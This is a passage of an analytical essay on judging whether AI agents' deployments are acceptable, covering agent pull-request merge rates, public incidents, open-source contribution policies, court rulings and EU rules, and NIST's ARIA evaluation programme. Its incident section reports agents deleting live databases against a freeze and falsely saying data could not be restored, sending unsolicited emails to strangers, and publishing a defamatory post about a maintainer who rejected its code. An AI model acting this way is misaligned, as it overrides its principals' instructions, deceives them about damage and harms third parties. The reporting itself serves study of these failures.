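Rejections are ambiguous too, because good code may be rejected for duplicating work that somebody else did first. *VeeReview* (2026) cites research in which projects rejected 46.41% of agents' proposed fixes, for 14 different reasons. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises another study, which found that most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicated work, and failed builds or tests.

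Merge rates also don't measure the work of reviewing, so maintainers could merge most of the pull requests agents send and still want fewer of them. One developer in AIDev submitted 164 pull requests with an agent in three days, almost as many as the 176 they had submitted without one in three years. In the infrastructure study, the median pull request was 302 lines long for undisclosed agents and 71 for humans. Farrag cites forum discussions in which developers say low-quality AI contributions shift work from the contributor to the reviewer.

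### A use that projects welcomed

Documentation, the written explanation of how software works, is the clearest exception to the agents' low acceptance rates. In the first version of AIDev, projects merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes and 76.5% of those by humans. Projects merged human work in general at almost the same rate as human documentation changes, so leniency about documentation alone does not explain Codex's result. In the later evaluation by type of task, Codex's rate was 92%. Claude Code also beat the human rate, with 85.7%, but on only about 14 changes.

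Li and colleagues suggest that writing documentation suits language models, and that reviewers risk less by accepting a bad paragraph than by accepting bad code. Many projects also lack people willing to write documentation. As with other pull requests, the developers who launched the agent probably merged some of these themselves. Still, the pattern is good evidence that maintainers welcome these changes, because they can easily decline any they dislike.

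Companies also keep using agents. According to Anthropic, a team at Adobe uses Claude Code to build and check the company's pricing and promotional pages in more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished changes. Anthropic supplies the agent and is describing a satisfied customer, so its account is better evidence that Adobe finds the agent useful than that the engineers like working with it.

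### Why continued use is weak evidence

Suppose 90% of the clinic's patients still book through the agent after a year. That is little evidence that they find it acceptable if the phone line has closed. Even if the line is open, every reminder may link to the agent, and many patients may use it only because they see it first. The 90% would be much stronger evidence if patients could reach a receptionist just as easily.

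Employees often have less choice than patients. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey covering 69 deployed agents, finds that 52% mainly serve the organisation's own staff and 40% serve outside customers. Garner Health, another of Anthropic's customers, made automated approval the default for all 550 employees. Their later use of it may show only that few changed the setting.

People can also keep using an agent that worries them. Anthropic (2025) analyzed its staff's usage data, surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, and conducted 53 interviews. It found both hope and concern about what AI was doing to their work. From the logs alone, these users would have seemed enthusiastic, since success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

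Quitting an agent is usually a stronger signal than continuing to use it, because quitting takes some effort and often has a specific cause. Deployers rarely learn the cause, because the person has left by the time anyone looks at the logs. The clinic could ask patients who switch to the phone why they did so, but it would still miss patients on the waiting list, who have no account to close even though the agent affects their appointments.

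## Incidents in which agents broke social norms

People who are affected by an agent but don't use it, such as patients on a clinic's waiting list, have no account to cancel, but they can complain in public if the agent does something bad enough. People recognise breaches of unwritten norms, so an incident may lead someone to write the norm down for the first time. Evaluators can then use the incident to find expectations that their tests left out. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, the people affected published their own descriptions of what happened.

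### A coding agent that ignored a freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the agent got empty results from a database query and responded by deleting the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and over 1,196 companies. It then claimed that nobody could restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that this was false and that the restore function worked.

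The agent's task was to build the app. A benchmark such as SWE-bench would have missed the deletion, because it runs tests on the code and has no live customer records to delete. A score based on the agent's own reports would have been even less reliable, since Lemkin complained that the agent had invented data and misreported a test. Comparing the final database with the one a correct run would have left, as τ-bench does, would have caught the deletion.

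Lemkin, the agent's principal, objected. The agent had violated an explicit instruction and the unwritten expectation that an assistant will accurately describe any damage it causes. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit had been using a single database for previewing, testing and live use. Replit promised Lemkin compensation, began separating the databases, and announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but pointed out that users still had no way to enforce a freeze.

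### Thank-you emails that nobody had asked for

AI Village is a project of the non-profit Sage in which AI agents, each with a computer and an email account, pursue a goal in public. On 22 December 2025, the operator asked its ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. In the message, published in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the operator told them that an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

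The agents mostly sent thank-you emails to strangers. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison used the project's logs to reconstruct how one of these emails was sent. On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 chose to thank Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. It found his address with a trick that reveals the email address behind a change on GitHub. It then wrote and sent a six-paragraph email, checked that its sent folder had gone from 58 messages to 59, and marked the act as complete.

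The agents had counted 157 completed acts by Christmas Day, but hardly any of them qualified under the operator's rule. AI Digest's summary of the week, which an AI model wrote, mentions one confirmed positive reply, from the owner of a chair-caning business. A score based on the operator's rule would have shown that the agents were failing, but not that they were annoying people, because an ignored email and one that enraged its recipient would both have scored zero.

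Pike wrote that he could not remember the last time he had been so angry. He objected to the money and resources that companies spend on AI as well as to being thanked by a machine, so a better-written email would not have helped. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop", and Dan Abramov, another developer, told the agents that spamming people "is not actually a 'kindness'".

The operators had already seen a warning sign a month earlier, when AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* described about 300 emails that the project's Claude agents tried to send to charities and games journalists within two weeks. The post focused on the emails' many false statements. Willison argues that this misses the point, because even an accurate email takes up a stranger's time, and a human should decide whether to do that.

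AI Village's co-creator Adam Binksmith replied that the emails had probably wasted very little time, but that people had reacted more negatively than the team expected. The team told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. It has since introduced a stricter rule requiring agents to submit the recipient and text of any such message for approval. According to AI Village's FAQ, the team approves a message only if it would provide substantial value to the recipient, because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it.

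### An attack on a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. On 10 February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, proposed a small change to speed up some of the library's code. In its request, *PR #31132*, the agent cited measurements in which the new code was 24% faster in one case and 36% in another.

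Shambaugh closed the request because the project required a human who understood each change and had reserved this easy task for new contributors. The agent responded by publishing a blog post about him. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that the post accused him of prejudice and speculated that he felt threatened. It also used personal information the agent had found online and presented invented details as fact.

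The change might well have passed a benchmark, since Shambaugh closed the request for reasons other than a fault in the code. Coding benchmarks usually end when the agent submits its work, so they do not test how it behaves if the work is rejected. Human contributors are expected to ask for an explanation or accept the decision, without attacking the reviewer's character. Shambaugh made this point in his public reply and added that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct. A Canadian tribunal had similarly held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer.

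The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In messages that The Shamblog published, the operator described the task as finding bugs in scientific software, fixing them and submitting the fixes. The agent also had instructions to blog about its work. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied requesting the attack or reading it before the agent published it.

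Willison (2026), in a note also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, points out that a person could easily have directed the agent to write the post. Shambaugh believes the operator's account. The attack broke the same norm either way, but if a person ordered it, the incident is weaker evidence about how agents behave by themselves.

The agent and its operator each published an apology, but the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that about a quarter of commenters on the dispute supported the agent and criticised Shambaugh for rejecting its code. Some people evidently agree with the agent's argument, "Judge the code, not the coder". Attacking a reviewer is a clear breach of conduct in most communities, but people still disagree about whether a project may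 reject good code because an agent wrote it.

### Model, permission or deployment

Stricter permissions would have prevented the Replit deletion, because an agent without access to the live database could not have deleted it, however poor its judgement. Replit's *Development and production* now describes separate databases for building an app and for running the published version.

A better model would probably have made the deletion less likely, but it is a less dependable remedy. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on the much newer Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports 30 hours of disruption and says the company has its data back.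 The case shows that an agent with access to live data can still destroy it, though one case does not show how often newer models make such mistakes.

Better models would have done less to protect the recipients of AI Village's emails. Models from more than one company sent them, and the goal encouraged contact with "a variety of different humans", so a more capable agent might have written to even more people. The approval rule would have prevented the emails if the person approving them considered the recipient's interests as well as the agent's progress. A different deployment would also have prevented them. At one point, the agents built a prototype of a web page where people could ask for help, which would have let them be kind only to people who wanted it.

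Asking for approval would not have been enough in the matplotlib case, because the operator had told the agent to stop asking. The operator's instructions also included a personality file that described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained the instruction "Don't stand down". The file also contained the rule "Don't be an asshole", which a better model might have given more weight. The operator switched between several models, so it is impossible to say which one needed to be better.

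The most convincing remedy here is to deploy the agent differently. The operator could have sent it only to projects that welcome agents, given it no blog, and shut it down after the first complaint. These steps required an attentive operator but no technical advance.

The three objectors also had very different means of getting a response. Lemkin was a paying customer, so Replit had a commercial reason to satisfy him. Pike had no relationship with AI Village, but its emails identified the project. The owner of the agent Shambaugh dealt with was unknown, so he could only ask publicly for that person to get in touch. Third parties have no contract to rely on, so it is important that they can find the deployer.

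### New rules for contributors

Many open-source projects now have written rules about AI, including webpack's *AI Usage Policy*, NumPy's *AI Policy*, Palaeoverse's *AI policy*, Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* and elementary's *Generative AI Policy*.

| Project | Code written with AI | What a human must do |
|---|---|---|
| webpack | Allowed with any tool | Review the work and answer for it |
| Palaeoverse | Allowed if labelled | Review the code, submit it and talk to maintainers |
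| NumPy | Allowed if disclosed | Understand the code, check it and submit it |
| Matplotlib | Allowed as an aid | Understand the code and handle all contact with the project |
| elementary | Banned | Do all the work without a language model |

The projects disagree about whether AI may write code, but all require a human to take responsibility for it. Most of these rules would have excluded MJ Rathbun's request, however good its code was.

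It is harder to show that the incidents caused the rules. The clearest case is a change to a small project's code of conduct, Erbosoft's *more CoC material to avoid matplotlib-style shenanigans*, whose title gives the reason. Matplotlib already required human involvement before the attack. The Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches researchers to program, was among the organisations that AI Village's agents had thanked by email. Its *Generative AI Contributions Policy*, updated in May 2026, bans contributions by agents, but it does not mention the email and draws on an earlier policy from the LLVM project.

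The reasons behind the rules help evaluators identify harms that testing the code cannot detect. The Carpentries calls unreviewed AI output an "extractive contribution" because it takes time from the maintainers who have to check it. silx's *Policy on generative AI* bans AI from easy tasks because their value lies in a human learning by doing them, so under this policy even a perfect solution from an agent defeats the task's purpose.

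The wording is still changing. On 23 February 2026, twelve days after the attack on Shambaugh, Golin (2026) proposed that NuttX, an operating system for small devices, adopt matplotlib's policy almost word for word. Another participant called the ban on agents too strict, arguing that someone who speaks little English might write the code themselves and reasonably want an agent to describe and submit it. Golin accepted AI help with the description but not automated submission. The version Golin quoted prohibited posting a language model's output as comments, but matplotlib's current guide explicitly allows people to use AI to translate or proofread their comments.

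Counting these policies would overstate how many communities had considered the question independently, because silx follows NumPy's policy, which is largely based on SciPy's. Projects that have had no trouble with agents also have less reason to write a policy, and many projects merge most of the changes that agents send them. The policies are good evidence that some communities have decided to hold people responsible for agents' contributions, but weak evidence of what open-source developers in general think.

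### How often such things happen

Incidents cannot show how common this behaviour is. Pike is famous, Lemkin was already posting daily about his experience with Replit, and Shambaugh wrote a detailed account on his own blog. If an agent had emailed its thanks to an obscure developer who then deleted the message, nobody else would have heard about it.

The complaint rate is weak evidence of how recipients felt, even in the AI Village case, where there is a rough total of the agents' acts. Three recipients are known to have objected, about one for every 50 acts the agents counted. Almost none of the others replied, and they may have been pleased, indifferent or irritated. A company that judged its agent only by complaints would treat their silence as approval.

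The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and groups reports of the same event, so that a widely covered event does not look like several. Its *Replit* page lists five reports under one incident, and its *SOUL.md* page lists six for the matplotlib case. The editors use words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly" for claims they have not established.

Neither practice recovers events that nobody reported, and the database does not record how many agents ran without trouble. If the number of entries doubled in a year, the cause might be worse behavior, twice as many agents, or more journalists looking for stories about them.

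Several reports of one incident may not be independent evidence either, since they often rely on the same person's posts. Reports can also introduce errors. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes how a news site withdrew its report on the matplotlib case because AI had made up quotations in it. Accounts can differ on simple details. SaaStr writes that Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters were about changing code during the freeze, whereas in The Register's report they seem to be about creating fictional records.

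To estimate how often agents break social norms, researchers also need records of days without incidents. AI Village has given researchers access to more than a year of its agents' transcripts. They could use these to count how often agents tried to contact strangers and how that changed with newer models. The results would apply best to agents with similarly open-ended goals, which few businesses would set.

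Researchers can also provoke failures deliberately. *Agents of Chaos* reports that agents repeatedly misjudged authority, ownership and proportionality. In one case, an agent with no tool for deleting emails disabled its entire email client to keep something confidential. A study like this can count the times an agent behaved properly as well as the times it failed, but the rate depends on the situations the researchers chose.

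A single incident justifies a new test, however rare the behaviour. The clinic could simulate a receptionist who refuses the agent's request for an urgent slot, and check whether the agent accepts the refusal, asks for a reason or starts messaging the receptionist's manager.

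## What courts, statutes and regulators require

A court can order a company to pay and a regulator can fine it, whereas an open-source project can enforce its policy on agents only by rejecting contributions. Laws and rulings come from procedures in which opposing sides can argue their case, so they are good evidence of what a society has decided to demand. They usually set only a minimum, so the clinic could comply with every statute that applies to its booking agent and still treat patients in ways the patients would reasonably object to.

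Legal duties seldom depend on how often an agent succeeds at its tasks. The European Union's AI Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, so an agent meant to decide which emergency patient a doctor sees first is subject to stricter rules than one meant only to move appointments. Courts consider who deployed the agent and what that organisation owed the person complaining. Some rules also depend on who was affected, since consumers often have rights that a company in the same position lacks.

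### An airline's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a deployer's responsibility is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same site that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week of the first purchase. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but did not pay the refund.

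The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. A customer making this claim must show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada owed this duty because the claimant was its customer. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of a website the airline was responsible for. Rivers also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another.

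Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (The two fares in the decision add up to $10 more than the total it uses, so Moffatt seems to have received $10 too little.)

Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision, and it does not bind other judges. Barry Sookman's blog (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also defended itself badly. It relied on contract terms without supplying a copy and gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Because the claim depended on a lack of reasonable care, a better-prepared company might have defended itself by showing that it had tested the chatbot carefully. A benchmark score could be evidence of such testing, though nobody knows how high it would have to be.

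Under this reasoning, some of the errors that benchmarks miss could be expensive. A real airline might have to compensate a customer who relied on a false promise of a refund, like the one an agent made in a τ-bench run. The reasoning is less useful to people who are not customers. A neighbour left holding a parcel has no commercial relationship with the parcel firm and would need some other basis to claim that the firm owed them a duty of care.

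### Whether a customer can let an agent into a shop

Unlike the Air Canada case, which involved a chatbot on the company's own website, the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity concerns one company's agent on another company's website. The agent in Perplexity's Comet browser can log in to a user's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its shop. Perplexity declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to another law firm, Ballard Spahr (2026), Amazon alleges that Comet kept accessing its shop after several cease-and-desist notices and sent private account information to Perplexity's servers.

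Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. Under the federal law, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. An earlier case seemed to favour Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords (Jones Day, 2026).

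On 9 March 2026, the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet's agent out of customers' accounts while the case continued. The court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access and that the users' permission could not replace Amazon's. The order never took effect, because the courts suspended it during the appeal.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges took to mean a person. They wrote that the agent "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The judges therefore had to decide whether Perplexity or the customer had accessed Amazon's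 computers.

The judges based their answer on how the agent works. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon. Since Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon's directly, the judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the help of a tool. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability, and they found its evidence of harm weak.

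The Ninth Circuit held only that Perplexity was probably not the party that entered. It did not decide whether a user's permission overrides the owner's refusal, though news reports often present the case as a test of that question. A footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service with users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users.

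The judges also indicated that Perplexity might count as the one entering Amazon's computers if its own servers contacted Amazon's directly or if it had more control over the agent. The ruling may therefore not protect the makers of the many agents that run entirely on a company's remote servers. Two agents could buy the same kettle for the same customer, with the same effect on Amazon, and only one maker would risk liability under the hacking law.

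Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. In it, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If that statement was about how the agent reaches Amazon, the accusation concerns the fact on which the ruling rests. The August ruling assessed only Amazon's likelihood of winning, so the merits were still undecided in late September.

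Amazon has also acted without going to court. On 20 September, it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and showed Muse's users a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It says Muse appears to store customers' login details, which would be a serious security problem, but Meta says the agent cannot see passwords. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, though some customers might prefer this.

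### What the EU AI Act asks of deployers

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and others serve a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The list includes triaging emergency patients but not booking routine appointments, so the vendor's stated purpose for the clinic's agent has legal consequences. If the clinic starts using a booking agent for emergency triage, it takes on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for a system's developer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, then requires the original vendor to tell the clinic about the system's known limitations, unless the vendor had clearly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one.

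Deployers of high-risk systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A clinic could formally comply by naming a trained receptionist, but Anthropic's test of manual approval suggests that the receptionist may stop reading what the agent proposes. The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. This addresses the right problem, but overseers who are aware of the tendency may still stop reading after many drafts.

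Some deployers must also assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. According to the law firm Freshfields, this duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, with an exception for critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. *Recital 96* of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives healthcare as an example of a public service, so a private clinic with a triage agent would probably have to do the assessment. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, which groups of people it will affect, what harm they might suffer, and how humans will supervise it. It must also plan for what to do if the harm occurs, and notify the authorities of the results.

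This duty comes closer than any other in the Act to a test of whether a use is acceptable, because it covers people who never use the system themselves. But the deployer only has to consider those people, and consulting their representatives is optional. The 2026 amendments let deployers reuse parts of a data protection assessment and provide for a standard questionnaire. This will save work but may encourage deployers to fill in the form without finding out anything new.

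The duty to disclose applies whatever the level of risk. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Participants in the Industry-Wide Forum consistently wanted this disclosure, and the rule makes it a legal requirement. The rule does not help people whom an agent affects without interacting with them. The patient who exchanges messages with the clinic's agent must be able to learn that it is software, but this does not help the next patient on the waiting list. The rule also does not clearly help a website that wants visiting agents to identify themselves, because it protects people and not other companies' servers.

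The amendments also changed the Act's timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives in consolidated form. The main dates are now:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including human oversight and the rights assessment | 2 December 2027 |
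| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems are exempt from these duties if they are in use before the date the duties start to apply to them, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Because vendors often replace the underlying model, this exemption could be large or very small for agents bought in 2027, depending on whether such a replacement counts as a significant change.

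The new dates are poor evidence of what Europeans find acceptable. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards, unfinished national arrangements and a heavier compliance burden than it expected. These reasons do not imply that an unsupervised hiring agent is more acceptable in 2026 than it will be in 2028.

### Liability for defective software

The AI Act mostly sets requirements that companies must meet in advance, while the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation after harm occurs. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical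 complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. If the clinic's agent wrongly cancelled a follow-up after an abnormal scan and the patient's cancer spread, the patient could have a claim against the agent's developer. The directive would not cover the deletion of a company's live database, as happened at Replit, because the company used the data professionally. It also would not cover a purely financial loss, or a humiliating message to a patient's manager unless the message caused a recognised psychological injury. Other laws, such as data protection law, may cover these harms.

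### Guidance written for agents

Regulators can publish guidance faster than legislatures can pass statutes. IMDA's framework is one of the first from a government body written specifically for agents. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks in advance, make particular people accountable for the agent, add technical controls, and help users take responsibility for how they use it. The framework is voluntary, but an organisation that ignores it is still accountable under existing law for what its agent does.

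Two UK regulators have published papers on agents. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent's dealings with customers much as they are for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. That is close to the result in *Moffatt*. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, likewise treats organisations as responsible for how their agents use personal data. It warns against giving an agent such a broad purpose that it can collect more information than the task needs. An agent with access to both a patient's scan results and work calendar could easily do this.

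Such papers show how regulators interpret existing law, though courts may disagree. The papers are most useful to a deployer for anticipating what an investigator would ask.

### The United States

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It might help someone like Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post. But that agent's operator had switched between several models, so Shambaugh could still have had trouble finding out which developer to sue.

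For now, most of the relevant rules come from the states. In California, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out an argument much like the one Rivers thought Air Canada was making. The person suing must still prove everything else, such as carelessness and loss. Nearly every state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that uses the term "electronic agent" for any program that acts without human review. Its drafters had much simpler programs in mind, but it provides a starting point for cases where an agent buys the wrong thing.

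### An agent buys the wrong ticket

Suppose a traveller in the United States tells a shopping agent to book a flight to Portland, Oregon, for less than $400. The agent buys a non-refundable $380 ticket to Portland, Maine, but reports that it has booked the flight to Oregon. The traveller discovers the mistake three days later. The traveller is the agent's principal, a software company runs the agent, and the airline is a third party that received an ordinary order.

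The traveller probably has a binding contract with the airline. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a program can form a contract even if no human reviewed its actions. The same law lets an individual undo some mistakes made when dealing with a seller's automated system, but only if that system gave no chance to correct them. Most airline websites give that chance by showing a confirmation page. The provision also covers only the individual's own mistakes, and here the traveller's software made the mistake. Airlines that sell tickets in the United States must generally allow free cancellation or a free hold for 24 hours if the flight is at least a week away, but the traveller has missed that period.

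Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, would give a fairly clear answer if the traveller had used a human travel agent. The airline could hold the traveller to the purchase if it reasonably believed the travel agent had authority to make it, and the traveller could then recover the loss from the travel agent for disobeying instructions. Software cannot owe duties or pay damages, so it is not an agent in the legal sense. The traveller could argue that the software company is the real travel agent and the program is only its tool, but the company could reply that the program is the traveller's own tool for buying the ticket.

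The company's reply resembles what the Ninth Circuit accepted about Comet. But the judges ruled only on computer access and did not decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for its agent's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. A court could therefore decide that the user enters the shop but the company is still responsible for a careless purchase. No settled rule determines which description applies to the ticket.

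The traveller's contract with the software company may decide the matter first, since terms of service often exclude or limit liability. A claim like Moffatt's is more promising. The traveller relied on the agent's statement that it had booked a flight to Oregon, and missed the chance to cancel for free. The traveller would still have to show that the company had not taken reasonable care. In the UK, a trader must perform a service for a consumer with reasonable care and skill, and cannot simply exclude this duty.

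Product liability law offers little help in recovering the price of a ticket, because that loss is purely financial. The EU directive does not cover such losses, and American courts generally refuse product liability claims for them.

The outcome could depend on what the traveller wrote and approved. If the traveller had written only "Portland", the company could blame the instruction. If the agent had displayed the full itinerary and the traveller had approved it, the traveller would have very little chance of recovering the money from anyone. In the polls, many people wanted to approve an agent's purchases, presumably for their own protection. Approval gives them a chance to catch mistakes, but it can also shift legal responsibility for any they miss from the company to them.

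The traveller would most likely lose the $380 unless the company chose to refund it. Few people would go to court over that amount, though Moffatt brought a claim over a similar one. The law is still unsettled partly because most such losses are too small to lead to a ruling that other courts must follow.

### Where the law and people's judgements differ

Conduct can be lawful and still meet widespread disapproval. AI Village's thank-you emails probably did not violate federal spam law, which covers commercial messages, but Rob Pike was furious to receive one. No general US federal law bans hiring without human review, though employers may not discriminate, and respondents in Eriksson and colleagues' survey rated the practice well below neutral. Some of the gap between law and public approval is deliberate, because banning everything that annoys people would be oppressive. Some exists only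 because legislators have not yet acted. A deployer cannot tell which reason applies just by checking that its agent is legal.

Conversely, some Amazon customers evidently want an agent to shop for them, but Amazon's terms forbid it. The customers' wishes don't settle whether the ban is justified. Amazon has a good reason to keep out software that mishandles passwords, but a much weaker one to insist that people look at its recommendations. A blind customer who struggles with the shop's pages has a stronger claim to use an agent than someone who wants to save a minute, yet the terms treat both alike. Goldman sees a dilemma, because ordinary people may unknowingly incur serious liability if websites can enforce such terms aggressively, but website owners need some power to keep out hostile software.

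A deployer should usually obey a law that forbids a popular use, both to avoid a penalty and because other people have planned on everyone following it. But a ban in one company's terms of service is much weaker evidence of what a society has decided than a statute is. Amazon wrote its terms alone, and its customers could only accept them or shop elsewhere.

The clinic could easily do more than the law requires by telling everyone on the waiting list that software moves appointments and giving them a number to call if they think the software has treated them unfairly. The AI Act's disclosure rule requires neither step for patients who never exchange a message with the agent.

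## Procedures that combine the evidence for one deployment

A clinic that has checked the law still has to decide whether to switch on its booking agent. It might have a benchmark score, a survey of its patients, records from a short trial and a lawyer's opinion, but no obvious way to combine them. Researchers have published several procedures for judging one system in one setting. They differ in what they measure and, more importantly, in whether a good result in one area can make up for a bad result in another.

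### NIST's ARIA programme

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a research programme called ARIA, short for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, describe how an evaluation works:

1. In model testing, evaluators send the application a fixed set of prompts to check that it can do what its developer claims.
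2. In red teaming, people try to make it misbehave.
3. In field testing, people use it as they normally would.
4. Annotators read the conversations from all three kinds of test and label them in the same way.
5. NIST combines the labels with the testers' own ratings into a risk score.

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe the pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications were chatbots, so the pilot tested the procedure but not its use on agents. Each performed one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning a trip. These stood in for tasks with more serious risks. A spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

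NIST (2025) published the test materials. For the meal planner, the scripted prompts asked for a barbecue menu suitable for a vegetarian, for someone with a nut allergy and for someone with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to make the application give recipes containing forbidden ingredients or refuse recipes it should have given. Field testers planned a meal around their own needs, then rated the application, including whether its suggestions had conflicted with their diet.

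The scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. NIST published them for three of the applications. The last column, a simple average of the three tests, is not from NIST.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | NIST's overall score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.99 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.38 |
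| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | 4.16 |

NIST's overall score is the worst of the scores for the three kinds of test, so good results in two cannot offset a bad result in the third. At the lower levels, however, NIST combines answers to individual questions by taking means and medians. Because a median may not reflect a minority's answers, it might not have changed even if two in five field testers had received a recipe they could not safely eat.

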